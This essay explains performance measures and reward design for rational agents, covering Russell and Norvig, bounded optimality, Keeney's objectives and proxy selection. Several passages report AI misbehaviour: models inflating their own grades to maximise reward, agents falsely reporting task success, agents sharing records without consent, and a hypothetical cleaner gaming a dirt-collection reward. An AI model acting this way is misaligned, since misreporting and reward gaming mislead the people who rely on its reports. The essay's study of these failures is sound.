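# Performance measures for rational agents and how to choose one

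## What makes an agent rational, and what a performance measure does

In artificial intelligence, a rational agent is a system that does the right thing, and a performance measure is the standard for judging how well it does. An agent can be a robot vacuum cleaner, a chess program, a driverless taxi or a person, since each takes in information and acts on it. The measure comes from outside the agent, usually from its designer. Choosing one is difficult because the agent's task may not determine how to balance competing goals. A taxi company wants safe trips, quick trips, legal driving, comfortable passengers and a profit, but the instruction to take people where they want to go does not specify how much of one to give up for another. Two informed designers could choose different measures without either making a mistake. A capable agent will pursue even a bad measure if its designers built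 it to do so.

Much of the vocabulary comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. In the third edition's chapter *Intelligent Agents*, an agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A robot might have cameras for sensors and motors for actuators, while a program receives keystrokes and network packets and writes to files or a screen. The environment is everything outside the agent that its actions can affect. A percept is what the sensors deliver at one moment, and the percept sequence is everything they have delivered so far. A policy, which Russell and Norvig call the agent function, is a rule that gives an action for every possible percept sequence. In principle, one could write it as an enormous table that pairs each percept sequence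 with an action. An agent following a policy in an environment produces a history, which is the sequence of states the environment passes through and, where they matter, the actions the agent took.

Calling something an agent is a way of analysing it, whether or not it has a mind. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, the first edition's version of the chapter, treat a clock as an agent with no percepts. If its owner takes it on a flight from California to Australia, it will show the wrong time, but they still count it as acting rationally because it cannot detect the journey.

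### The definition

If a policy is a table, a rational agent is one whose table has the correct action in every row. Russell and Norvig spell out "correct" as follows. For each possible percept sequence, a rational agent selects an action with the highest expected score on its performance measure, given the evidence in that percept sequence and whatever knowledge the agent has built in. So what is rational at a given moment depends on four things:

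- the performance measure;
- what the agent already knows about its environment;
- the actions it can perform;
- its percept sequence to date.

The definition does not require the agent to think in any particular way. An older tradition in AI, the "laws of thought" approach, emphasised correct inference, modelled on Aristotle's syllogisms. In the textbook's *Introduction*, Russell and Norvig explain why they want a broader standard. Correct reasoning is one way to arrive at a good action, but sometimes no action is provably correct and the agent still has to do something. Other good actions involve no inference, and a person who jerks a hand away from a hot stove usually does better than one who deliberates first. Russell and Norvig also prefer a mathematically precise standard, from which a designer can derive agents that provably meet it. They do not think human behaviour could supply one,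 since it is adapted to one particular environment.

Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that if we first ask only what an agent does, planning and logical reasoning become means of acting well, and a designer is free to leave them out. Some researchers at the time held that systems could do the right thing without them. A definition of rationality that required reasoning would have excluded those systems before anyone had tested them.

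Moral philosophers have several accounts of what makes an action "right", but AI has generally kept to consequentialism, which judges behaviour by its results, as the fourth edition of *Intelligent Agents* acknowledges. An agent's actions drive its environment through a sequence of states, and if the sequence is desirable, the agent has performed well. The performance measure scores how desirable the sequence is, so a designer can compare a reflex, a lookup table and an elaborate planner by the same standard. The measure can also penalise actions themselves if the history it scores includes them, for example by deducting points for breaking a traffic law even when nobody is harmed.

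A performance measure should be based on an agent's effects on the environment, not on the agent's opinion of its own work. Some agents could not give an opinion, and others would delude themselves. If a designer scored an agent on its own satisfaction, the agent could get a perfect score by persuading itself that all was well. People do something similar when they fail to win a prize and decide they never wanted it. Russell and Norvig therefore insist on an objective measure "imposed by some authority", meaning that outside observers set and apply the standard.

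### Rationality and omniscience

Because the definition concerns the expected score, a rational agent can still do badly. In Russell and Norvig's example, someone walking along the Champs-Élysées sees an old friend across the street and, with no traffic nearby, starts to cross. A cargo door falls off an airliner at 33,000 feet and crushes him before he reaches the other side. His decision to cross was still rational, because nearly all such crossings succeed and he could not have foreseen the door. An omniscient agent, which knows the actual outcome of each action, would have stayed on the pavement, but nobody can build such an agent.

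The first edition adds that a pedestrian with radar for detecting falling doors, or with a steel cage strong enough to repel them, would be more successful but no more rational. The radar supplies an extra percept and the cage an extra action, but the first pedestrian chose just as well with what he had. A good result in a single run may therefore be partly due to luck and equipment. Judging the choice itself requires considering what it would yield on average for an agent with those sensors and actions.

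An agent's ignorance of a danger does not always make its action rational. Suppose a pedestrian steps into a busy road without looking, and a truck hits her. Her percept sequence contained no truck, but Russell and Norvig argue that she was still irrational, both because crossing a busy road with so little information was too risky and because looking first would have been a better action. They call taking an action to improve later percepts information gathering, and they treat it as an important part of rationality.

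They also require a rational agent to learn, and they use the sphex wasp as an example of failure. The wasp drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes inside to check it, and comes out to pull the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again. It will repeat this through dozens of interventions without learning from the evidence that its plan is failing.

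### The formal version

Russell and Subramanian express these ideas mathematically as follows, though their notation differs slightly. Time passes in steps. At each step *t*, the environment is in some state, the sensors deliver a percept that depends on that state, and the policy π turns the percepts received so far into an action. The state and the action determine the next state. A policy π and an environment *E* therefore determine a whole history, *h*(π, *E*).

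A performance measure is a function *G* that assigns a real number to each history. The definition doesn't require *G* to be simple or the agent to have any access to it.

A designer rarely knows exactly which environment the agent will meet, so the designer gives each possible environment a probability *p*(*E*). The value *J* of a policy is then its average score, with each environment counting in proportion to its probability:

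*J*(π) = Σ *p*(*E*) · *G*(*h*(π, *E*)), summed over the environments *E*.

If chance also plays a part within an environment, *J* averages over that too. *J*(π) is therefore the expected value of *G* when the agent follows π, and a perfectly rational agent has a policy with the highest *J*. The walker on the Champs-Élysées had a policy with a good *J*, even though *G* was disastrous that day. Scoring by an average is also a choice, and the axioms of expected utility theory support it.

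Russell and Norvig's verbal definition applies to each percept sequence separately, whereas the formula ranks whole policies. The two agree for any percept sequence that has some chance of occurring. If the agent could have done better after such a sequence, changing the policy only there would give a higher *J*, so the original policy cannot have been the best.

### A worked example: the vacuum world

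The chapter's running example is a world small enough to work through by hand. It has two squares, A and B, each either clean or dirty. A vacuum cleaner perceives which square it is in and whether there is dirt there. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. Sucking always works, and clean squares stay clean.

One agent, the mover, sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise goes to the other square, forever. Another, the stopper, does the same until it knows that both squares are clean, and then does nothing. Each agent starts in A with both squares dirty and runs for 1,000 time steps. The measure awards one point for each clean square at each time step, counted after the agent's action.

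Both agents clean A at step 1 and earn one point. At step 2 they move to B and earn one more. At step 3 they clean B and earn two. From step 4 to step 1,000 the floor stays clean whatever they do, so each earns two points a step for 997 steps, or 1,994 points. Both finish with 1,998 points, although the mover has spent almost the whole run moving between clean squares.

If the performance measure also subtracts one point for every move, the mover loses 998 points, because it moved once at step 2 and then 997 times from step 4 onwards. The stopper moved once, so it loses one point.

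| | Mover | Stopper |
|---|---|---|
| One point per clean square per step | 1,998 | 1,998 |
| The same, less one point per move | 1,000 | 1,997 |
| First measure, average over all starts | 1,999.25 | 1,999.25 |
| Second measure, average over all starts | 1,000.25 | 1,998.25 |

The last two rows are values of *J*, calculated on the assumption that the eight possible starting states (two agent positions times four dirt patterns) are equally likely.

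Russell and Norvig state that the mover is rational under the first measure and leave the proof as an exercise. When the mover starts in A with both squares dirty, it cleans the floor in three steps, the fewest any agent needs. It also cleans as fast as possible from each of the other seven starts. Since no agent can do better from any start, no agent can have a higher average score, whatever probabilities the designer assigns to the starts.

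The same behaviour is badly irrational under the second measure. We therefore cannot tell whether an agent is rational by studying the agent alone. We also have to know what it is supposed to achieve, which here depends on whether the designer minds the electricity and the noise. The designer could also have chosen to measure the amount of dirt collected, in which case an agent could do well by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

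The other items on the list of four matter too. Suppose the agent loses a point for each move, starts on a clean square, and assigns probability *p* to the other square being dirty. If that square is dirty, the agent can cross over, clean it at step 2, and gain a point at each of the 999 steps from then on. The move is worth making if 999*p* is greater than 1, so a probability of about one in a thousand is enough to justify it. An agent that knows the other square is clean should stay where it is.

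A change of measure can also change what the designer has to build. One of the textbook's problems, in the online *Artificial Intelligence AIMA Exercises*, is whether the agent needs internal state when each move loses a point. It does, because although the mover needs only its current percept, an agent in a clean square that remembers nothing cannot tell whether it has already dealt with the other one. A rule such as "leave A when it is clean, stay in B when it is clean" works if the agent starts in A. If it starts in B with both squares dirty, it cleans B and stays there for the rest of the run, leaving A dirty. It then scores 1,000 points, compared with 1,997 for the stopper.

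Another exercise in the set is to show that the rational action can depend on the time step as well as on the state of the environment. In the vacuum world, for example, if each move deducts a point, an agent that crosses to a square known to be dirty gains points overall when at least three steps remain. With two steps left it breaks even, and with one step left it loses a point.

### The measure outside and the utility function inside

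Neither vacuum cleaner needs to contain the measure by which its designer judges it; the mover, for example, is a two-line rule. Russell and Norvig leave the measure out of their basic agent program because observers apply it from outside, and because an agent can often score highly without any explicit knowledge of it, as a calculator's square-root routine does.

Some agents have their own standard, a utility function, which represents preferences over outcomes as numbers that the agent can use to choose. For a taxi, a goal such as reaching the destination only separates success from failure, and many routes succeed. With a utility function, the taxi can rank those routes, trade speed against safety where they conflict, and weigh how likely a result is against how much it matters. *Intelligent Agents* describes the utility function as "essentially an internalization" of the performance measure.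 Russell and Norvig add that if the two agree, an agent that maximises its expected utility will also be rational by the external measure.

An agent whose utility is a positive multiple of the performance measure *G* plus a constant, such as 2*G* + 5, will prefer policies with a higher average *G*. Ranking histories in the same order as *G* is not enough when chance is involved, because the agent must also agree with the measure about how much better one history is than another. Suppose that a safe policy scores 1,000 for certain, while a risky one scores either 0 or 1,900 with equal chances, for an average of 950. An agent whose utility is the square of *G* ranks these three outcomes in the same order as the measure. But it values the safe policy at 1,000,000 and the risky one at 1,805,000 on average, so it chooses the risky policy even though the safe one has the higher average score.

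An agent can't learn its utility function from percepts alone. A chess program may perceive that it has checkmated its opponent, but it also needs an outside signal that checkmate is good. A taxi that earns no tips after rough rides can learn to drive more gently only if an outside standard counts the missing tips as a loss. Russell and Norvig want this standard to be fixed and conceptually outside the agent, so that the agent can't modify it to suit its own behaviour, though the fourth edition of *Intelligent Agents* allows that the measure may be unknown.

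### Pollock's objection: judging the reasoning

The philosopher John Pollock, who developed an artificial reasoner called OSCAR, accepted that rational agents do the right thing but thought this could mean two things. On the OSCAR project's website, Pollock distinguishes two kinds of agent. Goal-oriented agents carry out narrow tasks, and how they do so matters little as long as the job gets done. "Anthropomorphic" agents help people with intellectual work by drawing conclusions and making decisions, and they have to be rational by human standards. An assistant that reached the correct diagnosis through an absurd argument would get full marks for the outcome, but it would be useless to a doctor who had to rely on the argument.

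Pollock (2000), in *Rational cognition in OSCAR*, doubted that anyone could produce a metric that makes good reasoning the goal and scores the agent on it. He also argued that a successful one would not explain what rationality is. The metric would have to measure how far the agent's individual cognitive acts tend to be rational, and to build it, someone would already need a standard for those acts.

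In the draft book *Rational Cognition*, Pollock compares the standard for rationality to grammar. Competent speakers make mistakes but can recognise them on reflection, and linguists build their theories on such judgements. Pollock suggests that people know how to reason in much the same way, and that philosophers' intuitions about rationality come from the same ability to notice mistakes.

However, Pollock did not want to make human habits the final test of rationality. He cites psychological evidence that people naturally infer Q from "if P then Q" and P, but that inferring not-P from "if P then Q" and not-Q seems unnatural at first and has to be learned. An artificial agent that had the second rule built in but otherwise resembled a human would depart from human norms, and Pollock saw no reason to call it irrational. He therefore added a broader, "generic" notion of rationality, which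 assesses a mind's design by how well it achieves its design goal. That goal could be survival, though spreading their genes is a better candidate for living things, and the designer of a kamikaze robot warrior wants neither. Pollock concluded that no design goal has a privileged status. But he thought some features, such as long-range planning and the ability to withdraw a conclusion when new information undermines it, help with so many goals that one can compare designs from a fairly neutral position.

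This brings Pollock much closer to Russell and Norvig, who also deny that one measure suits every agent. The rest of the objection seems correct but limited. A designer can include reasoning in the measure, at least the reasoning the agent shows its user, since that is part of the agent's effect on the world. But the designer must already have a view of what good reasoning is. The same is true of careful driving and even clean floors. Russell and Norvig's definition determines what counts as rational only once someone has supplied a standard.

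### The limits of computation, and bounded optimality

On a common reading of decision theory, a rational agent considers every possible action and picks one with the highest expected utility. Pollock also objected, as many others do, that no real agent could do this, because there are infinitely many possible actions. He did not accept an impossible rule as a norm of human rationality.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates the difficulty with an example from Leonard Savage. Suppose someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from what the person already knows, so the theory of rational belief requires them to work it out before betting, even if the calculation would cost more than the prize.

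The usual obstacle to perfect rationality is infeasibility, though people sometimes call it uncomputability. Russell and Subramanian distinguish the two. A policy is computable if some program eventually returns the action it specifies, and feasible on a given machine if some program there returns the action in time. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Under tournament rules, its clock would run out before it moved, so its actual policy would be to make no move and lose. The definition of perfect rationality takes the best of all policies, including those that no program on the machine can carry out.

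One response, proposed by the statistician I. J. Good, is for an agent to maximise expected utility after allowing for the time and computation that deliberation takes. On Russell and Subramanian's reading, the agent would then have to choose the best way to deliberate about each decision, which often takes more computation than the original problem. Herbert Simon proposed instead that an agent search until it finds an option that meets a preset level of acceptability. Russell and Subramanian grant that this describes some real decision-makers well, but it did not yield a general account of how a limited agent ought to behave.

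Their own proposal, bounded optimality, starts from what the designer controls, which is the program. Fix a machine *M*. Only a finite number of programs can run on it. Each program *l*, when it runs on *M*, produces some policy, delays included: if it is still calculating when a step passes, then its action at that step may be to do nothing. Call that policy π(*l*, *M*) and give it a value *J* in the usual way, with the same measure and the same environments. A bounded-optimal program is one with the highest value among those that the machine can run:

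*l** = the *l* that maximises *J*(π(*l*, *M*)), over all programs *l* that can run on *M*.

A best program for a given computer always exists, because a finite set of values has a largest member. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, says this attracted him to the idea because he wanted a definition of intelligence that was bound to have a solution. A computer with eight megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold two to the power of 67 million different programs. Most of them do not play legal chess. Of those that do, at least one has the best expected results in tournaments, and that is the standard for chess on that computer even if nobody ever finds the program.

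An example from Russell and Subramanian shows how the standard differs from giving the best possible answer. An automated mail sorter has to read an address and route each piece before the next one arrives, or else it jams. They model such an agent as a sequence of decision procedures, each with a running time and a quality. In one numerical example, the procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds. The seven-second procedure gives the best answers, but it finishes in time only 30% of the time, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The five-second procedure finishes in time half the time, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running all three from shortest to longest and keeping the best answer so far also has an expected value of 0.25, and no other order does better. If the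 deadline always fell at eight seconds, the seven-second procedure would be the best choice.

Bounded optimality answers the objection because the agent no longer has to do impossible amounts of calculation, but the designer may have to do a great deal to find the right program. Russell and Subramanian do not name the best chess program for their eight-megabyte machine. Their proofs cover a simple class of machines in tasks with time pressure, and for more complex systems they use a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. The standard also varies with the hardware, so a faster mail sorter may need a different program to be bounded-optimal. Russell and Norvig use perfect rationality as a starting point for most of their textbook because it simplifies the analysis, though they admit that it is out of reach in complicated environments.

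Both definitions use the performance measure in the same way, and limiting an agent's computation doesn't correct a flawed measure. If the designer's measure doesn't penalize movement, a bounded-optimal vacuum cleaner may still move back and forth between two clean squares for 997 steps.

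## Deciding which outcomes to count

Writing a performance measure begins with choosing its attributes, the variables it takes into account. A vacuum cleaner's attributes might be clean squares and moves, and a taxi's might be trip time, cost and injuries. Russell and Norvig's general rule in *Intelligent Agents* is to choose attributes that reflect what you actually want in the environment, rather than how you think the agent should behave.

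This rule is easy to break without noticing. Because a vacuum cleaner's job is to suck up dirt, a designer might award it one point for each unit it collects. Suppose the machine in the two-square world can also empty its bag onto the floor, and each dirty square holds one unit. It can't collect dirt on two steps in a row, because sucking cleans the square under it, but it can earn 500 points by alternating between sucking and dumping for all 1,000 steps. An agent that cleans both squares and stops earns 2. If the dumping agent stays on square A, then B stays dirty throughout and A is clean only half the time, so the earlier measure of one point per clean square per step would give it 500 points, compared with 1,998 for the agent that stops.

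Rewarding dirt collection would have looked harmless on a machine that could not empty its own bag, because such a machine can score at most 2 points and has to clean both squares to get them. The designer rewarded an activity that normally goes with a clean floor, but the dumping action let the machine keep collecting dirt without keeping the floor clean. Rewarding the clean floor itself is safer because the designer doesn't have to foresee every way of collecting dirt.

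### Why the agent should not mark its own work

Someone still has to check whether the floor is clean, and asking the agent is often easiest. Russell and Norvig warned that an agent scored on its own opinion could succeed by deluding itself. Africa and Ting tested something close to this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025). They trained two small language models to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one condition, each model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward. On the summaries, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while its accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, stayed near 0.05. With outside grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

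An honest grade for an imperfect answer is below 1, but a model can always give itself a 1, so it maximizes its reward by awarding itself full marks whatever it writes. In a third condition, the models graded themselves but the grades had no effect on the reward. Their grades for summaries still exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades affected the reward. So some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and removing the incentive did not make the self-assessments reliable.

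Larger agents also report successes that never happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined failed runs on simulated customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or refunding an order. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in 45–48% of the failures. In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was 3%, though Advani would want to see more settings of this kind before attributing the difference to the checking. An agent can also report a false success because it was misinformed. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), one agent submitted a product return, received a forged success message, and reported the task complete without looking at the order's status. A measure based on the order's actual status would have caught the mistake.

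### From a list of aims to a few ends

To score what people want, a designer has to know what that is, but the things people mention first are often only ways of getting it. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, an article for oil and gas engineers, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney defines a fundamental objective as something that matters in itself and a means objective as something that matters only because it helps to achieve a fundamental one. His procedure for telling them apart is to list everything one hopes to achieve and ask why one cares about each item.

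Keeney's example is an oil pipeline. Following safety procedures matters because it helps ensure good construction, and good construction matters because it prevents accidents. Preventing accidents saves lives, protects the environment and keeps the pipeline running, which raises revenue and reduces repair costs. The company can stop asking why something matters when it reaches lives, the environment, revenue and costs, and it should use these to compare its options.

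One can always ask again why an outcome matters. Revenue, for instance, matters to a company because of what it can do with the money. According to Keeney's 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*, where to stop depends on the decision, and an end in one decision can be a means in another. A sensible place to stop is where the next answer would involve things the agent can't affect. For example, a taxi can get a passenger to work sooner, but it can't affect what she does there.

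In research cited in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), people making important personal decisions often missed up to half of the objectives they later recognised as important. According to Keeney, the forgotten objectives matter to people about as much as the ones they list. He advises writing a list, trying to double its length, and then imagining particular options and asking what would be good or bad about each. If several people are involved, each should make a list alone first, because people in a group anchor on one another's suggestions.

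Some researchers now use language models for part of this job. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), one model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. They discuss what objectives people might have, identify which ones can be measured from the agent's observations, and turn those into code. This may well recover objectives that a person forgot. But an objective that can't be measured this way can still matter, so someone should keep a record of the ones the models discard.

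### Finding something to measure

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, adapt Keeney's approach to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. They first reduce a task to its fundamental objectives and then look for a proxy for each, meaning something measurable that can stand in for it. Their running example is driving:

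| First list | Fundamental objective | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic and construction | Minimise time | Trip duration |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Minimise cost | Trip cost |
| Drive safely | Minimise collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk |
| Drive smoothly | Minimise passenger discomfort | Passenger satisfaction |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a lurch.

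Shi and Knox also suggest what to do when a proxy is missing or unsuitable. If an objective has no measurable proxy, the designer should break it into more concrete parts. Comfort, for example, might be split into noise, temperature and sway. If the proxy is unavailable during training, the designer can use one of its causes. A simulator has no passengers to give ratings, but it can calculate jerk. If the agent could game a proxy, the designer should use several, chosen so that the agent can do well on all of them only by behaving roughly as intended. A taxi that learned to beg for five-star ratings would gain less if its score also included jerk and repeat bookings. It is hard to know when the set is diverse enough, because the designer has to anticipate how the agent might game it.

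Peak acceleration seems a poor proxy for collisions. A car decelerates sharply when it hits a wall, but may not when it hits a pedestrian. Suppose an 1,800-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian without braking. If the two move off together, conservation of momentum implies that the car slows by only 0.4 metres per second. If the impact lasts a tenth of a second, the car's average deceleration is 4 metres per second squared, while an emergency stop on a dry road can reach about 8. On these rough figures, a measure that penalised peak acceleration would rate hitting the pedestrian above stopping in time.

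The proxy also records only the worst moment of a trip, so after one violent stop a gentler collision would not change the score. Acceleration and jerk are more natural measures of passenger comfort. For safety, the designer could count collisions, or count the injuries and damage that make collisions matter, because a collision count treats a scraped bumper and a death the same. Serious injuries are too rare for an agent to learn much from them during training, but the designer could then follow Shi and Knox's own advice and measure a cause of injuries, such as driving too close to other road users.

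### Choosing a few variables to cover the rest

A long list of proxies is expensive to measure, and some of them overlap. Shi and Knox's second step shortens the list by drawing a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. Suppose a designer wants to account for trip time and fuel, and draws both as effects of distance and congestion:

- distance → trip time, distance → fuel
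- congestion → trip time, congestion → fuel

Shi and Knox count a variable as covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. Suppose measuring distance costs 1, congestion 3, trip time 2 and fuel 4. Selecting trip time and fuel costs 6. Selecting distance and congestion costs 4 and covers all four variables, so it is the better choice. Selecting only distance would cost 1 but leave congestion uncovered, and therefore trip time and fuel too.

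On larger graphs, a selection works if it blocks every path from a variable with no causes to a variable the designer needs to cover. Shi and Knox prove that finding the cheapest selection is equivalent to a standard network flow problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

The mathematics is sound, but covering a variable in this sense doesn't guarantee that the reward will protect it. The example graph leaves out the taxi's speed. An agent rewarded for short distances and light congestion could drive very slowly along an empty road and make its passenger late without losing any reward. The method works only if the graph contains every important cause, including the agent's own actions.

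A reward that includes all the causes may still combine them wrongly. Shi and Knox use a weighted sum, whose weights they fit in a later step. But trip time is distance multiplied by minutes per kilometre. A trip of 2 kilometres at 6 minutes per kilometre takes 12 minutes, and so does a trip of 6 kilometres at 2 minutes per kilometre. A trip of 4 kilometres at 4 minutes per kilometre takes 16 minutes. Any weighted sum of distance and minutes per kilometre gives the 16-minute trip a score halfway between the scores of the other two, so it can never rank that trip last. The designer could add the product of the two variables to the sum, but that product is trip time itself.

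Loops cause a further problem. Trip time and collisions affect each other: a driver in a hurry is more likely to crash, and a crash makes the trip longer. Since the method can't handle loops, Shi and Knox keep only the arrow from whichever variable can be measured first, which they take to be trip time. If the graph contained nothing else, trip time would then cover collisions, and the method would select trip time alone. The reward would favour fast trips and deduct nothing for a crash beyond the delay. A fuller graph would include other causes of collisions, such as following distance, but the designer would have to think of them all.

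Shi and Knox report no experiments, so it is unclear how often these problems would arise in practice. The graph looks more useful for finding duplicates and choosing training signals than for deciding what the performance measure should contain. Replacing effects with their causes reverses the direction of Keeney's questions, which lead from means to ends.

### Missing and repeated attributes

If a performance measure omits an attribute, two histories that differ only in that attribute get the same score, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. Russell and Norvig's list of goals for a taxi includes obeying traffic laws and not disturbing other drivers. Neither is among Shi and Knox's four objectives, which are only an illustration. A taxi scored on those four alone would hold up a hundred other drivers for a minute each if doing so saved its passenger one second. Changing the weights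 on the four objectives would not reliably prevent this, because the score doesn't include the other drivers' time.

A redundant attribute makes the measure count the same thing twice. To avoid this, Keeney recommends leaving means objectives out of the evaluation when the ends they serve are already in it. Suppose a taxi loses one point for each minute of the trip and another for each minute in traffic. One route takes 30 minutes on clear roads, while another takes 24 minutes, including 10 in traffic. The first loses 30 points and the second loses 34, so the taxi takes the first and the passenger arrives six minutes later. If she also finds traffic stressful, the extra deduction may be right. Asking why traffic matters shows whether it is a separate attribute or only another way of counting trip time.

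### An experiment with non-experts

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2025) compared two ways for people without AI expertise to tell a machine what to do. One was a goal, a list of facts that should be true at the end. The other was a reward function, a table of points for taking particular actions while particular facts were true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding a suitcase. The comparison used three simple tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to carry a passenger and charge its battery.

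In the main study, 15 people watched a video of the desired behaviour in each task and tried to specify it as both a goal and a reward function, producing 45 of each. The researchers compared each goal with the correct list. For each reward function, they calculated the behaviour that would earn the most points and compared it with the video. Only 17.8% of the goals were correct, against 46.7% of the reward functions, although the researchers had expected goals to be easier. The 46.7% includes 8.9 percentage points for reward functions that also allowed other behaviour.

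The most common mistake with goals was to list intermediate steps. People wrote that the robot should be holding the suitcase, although it had put the suitcase down by the end of the video. They described the agent's behaviour instead of its result, a habit that Russell and Norvig's rule is meant to correct. The robot can't meet a goal that includes both steps, because it can't end up holding the suitcase and having put it down. A reward function, however, can give points for picking up the suitcase along the way and still produce the right behaviour.

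The gap disappeared in two follow-ups. When new videos showed which facts became false, five people got 73.3% of goals and 66.7% of reward functions right. In a version of the suitcase task where people gave points for facts alone, without actions, another 15 people got 66.7% right with each method. A separate group of 15 saw a goal or reward function and chose which of three videos it would produce. They chose correctly 93.3% of the time for goals and 91.1% for reward functions. Rani and colleagues conclude that the two methods are about equally usable, though people preferred goals and took about 82 seconds to specify one, compared with 149 seconds for a reward function.

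The samples are small, and the tasks are simple and involve no chance. More importantly, a specification was correct if it reproduced behaviour that the participants had already seen. Real designers often don't know what the best behaviour looks like, and points for intermediate steps can then encourage the wrong behaviour, as they do for the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt. (Extra rewards of a special form provably leave the best policy unchanged.) The participants also chose from a list of six or seven facts, which may explain why they included too many more often than too few. In the research on forgotten objectives, people had to come up with the list themselves.

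### When people care how the agent gets there

People sometimes care about how an agent achieves an outcome as well as the outcome itself. A patient may want an insurer to pay for a walker, but not if her agent sends out her medical records without permission. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 language models three times each on 47 simulated cases of this kind, built from real ones. The agents achieved every required outcome in 921 of the 1,974 runs, which would earn full marks on a measure of outcomes alone, but they broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those runs. The most frequent problem was acting without a required permission, usually the patient's consent.

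One reply is to count the agent's actions as part of the outcome, so that the measure can deduct points for sharing records without consent, just as it can for breaking a traffic law. Moral philosophers do the same when they try to fit duties into theories that judge acts by their outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that they treat a broken promise as part of the outcome, which then ranks lower than an otherwise equal outcome without one.

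Critics find this gimmicky, and some think it gets the explanation backwards, since in their view a broken promise is bad only because breaking it was wrong. Neither objection matters much to a designer, who needs a score that leads to the right choices and can leave its moral explanation to others. But the designer has to decide whose conduct to count. Suppose Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. If the measure deducts a point for every broken promise, he should break his, since that means one broken promise instead of two. Many people think he should keep it. A designer who agrees with them has to penalise the agent's own broken promises more heavily than other people's.

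Including actions also makes the rule about outcomes much weaker. For any policy, one can write a measure that awards a point whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes, and the policy is then rational by that measure. A designer who scores every action has written down the behaviour they already had in mind. Scoring results instead lets the agent find methods the designer doesn't know, which is a major advantage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the example of a designer who rewards an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. They also argue that the freedom to find its own methods is dangerous in a very capable agent, because the strategies open to it include extreme ones.

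Rules about conduct can also be trivial or hard to check. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 customer-service runs with perfect outcome scores broke at least one procedural rule. But in 128 of a wider set of 140 runs, the agent broke a rule against messaging the customer and calling a software tool in the same turn, which may have harmed nobody. Vasudevan and colleagues left 134 conduct rules out of their grades because applying them required judgement about what the agent had said.

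Keeney's question helps the designer decide which rules belong in the measure. If a rule against combining messages with tool calls exists only to prevent errors, the designer can score the errors instead. But if a patient is entitled to decide who sees her records, her consent belongs in the measure, because sharing them without asking wrongs her even when she gets the walker and nobody misuses the information.

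## Scoring a whole run: time and chance

After deciding what to count, a designer still has to combine the counts into a single score. Suppose only the number of clean squares on a floor matters. A run gives a new count at every step, and if chance plays a part, the same policy can lead to many runs. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that scores have to be combined both across time and across possibilities, and that each combination commits the designer to some rule.

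### Adding up over time

Russell and Norvig note in *Intelligent Agents* that two cleaners can achieve the same average cleanliness in different ways. One works constantly but never cleans very well, while the other alternates between thorough cleaning and long rests. Suppose people keep walking over a floor of ten squares during a ten-hour run. The steady cleaner keeps 6 squares clean throughout. The sprinter keeps all 10 clean for six hours and then rests for four, during which every square is dirty. The late sprinter does the same but rests first.

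| Rule | Steady | Sprinter | Late sprinter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Average per hour | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum, discounted by 0.9 per hour | 39.1 | 46.9 | 30.7 |
| Worst hour | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the square roots of the hourly counts | 24.5 | 19.0 | 19.0 |

The sum counts a clean square the same at any hour, however many other squares are clean. Six perfect hours can therefore make up for four filthy ones. The average ranks runs in the same order if they all last equally long. If the agent can affect the length, the two rules may give different rankings. For example, keeping 8 squares clean for five hours gives a higher average than keeping 6 clean for ten, but a lower total, 40 instead of 60. In a run that never ends, the sum can grow without limit, while no finite stretch affects the long-run average. A cleaner that does nothing for its first thousand hours and then keeps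 every square clean forever has the same long-run average as one that kept them all clean from the start.

Discounting multiplies each hour's count by 0.9 for every hour that came before it, so a clean square in the tenth hour is worth only 0.39 of one in the first. This makes sense if the run might stop early. Suppose there is a 10% chance after each hour that the building closes for good. The cleaner then has a 0.9 chance of reaching the second hour and a 0.81 chance of reaching the third, and the discounted sum is its expected total. If the building will certainly stay open, the designer needs some other reason to prefer early hours. Abel and Ho suggest that reinforcement learning researchers arguably adopted discounting as their standard rule because it makes values easy to compute, and that average reward is harder to work with. But ease of computation doesn't make a clean floor more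 valuable in an earlier hour.

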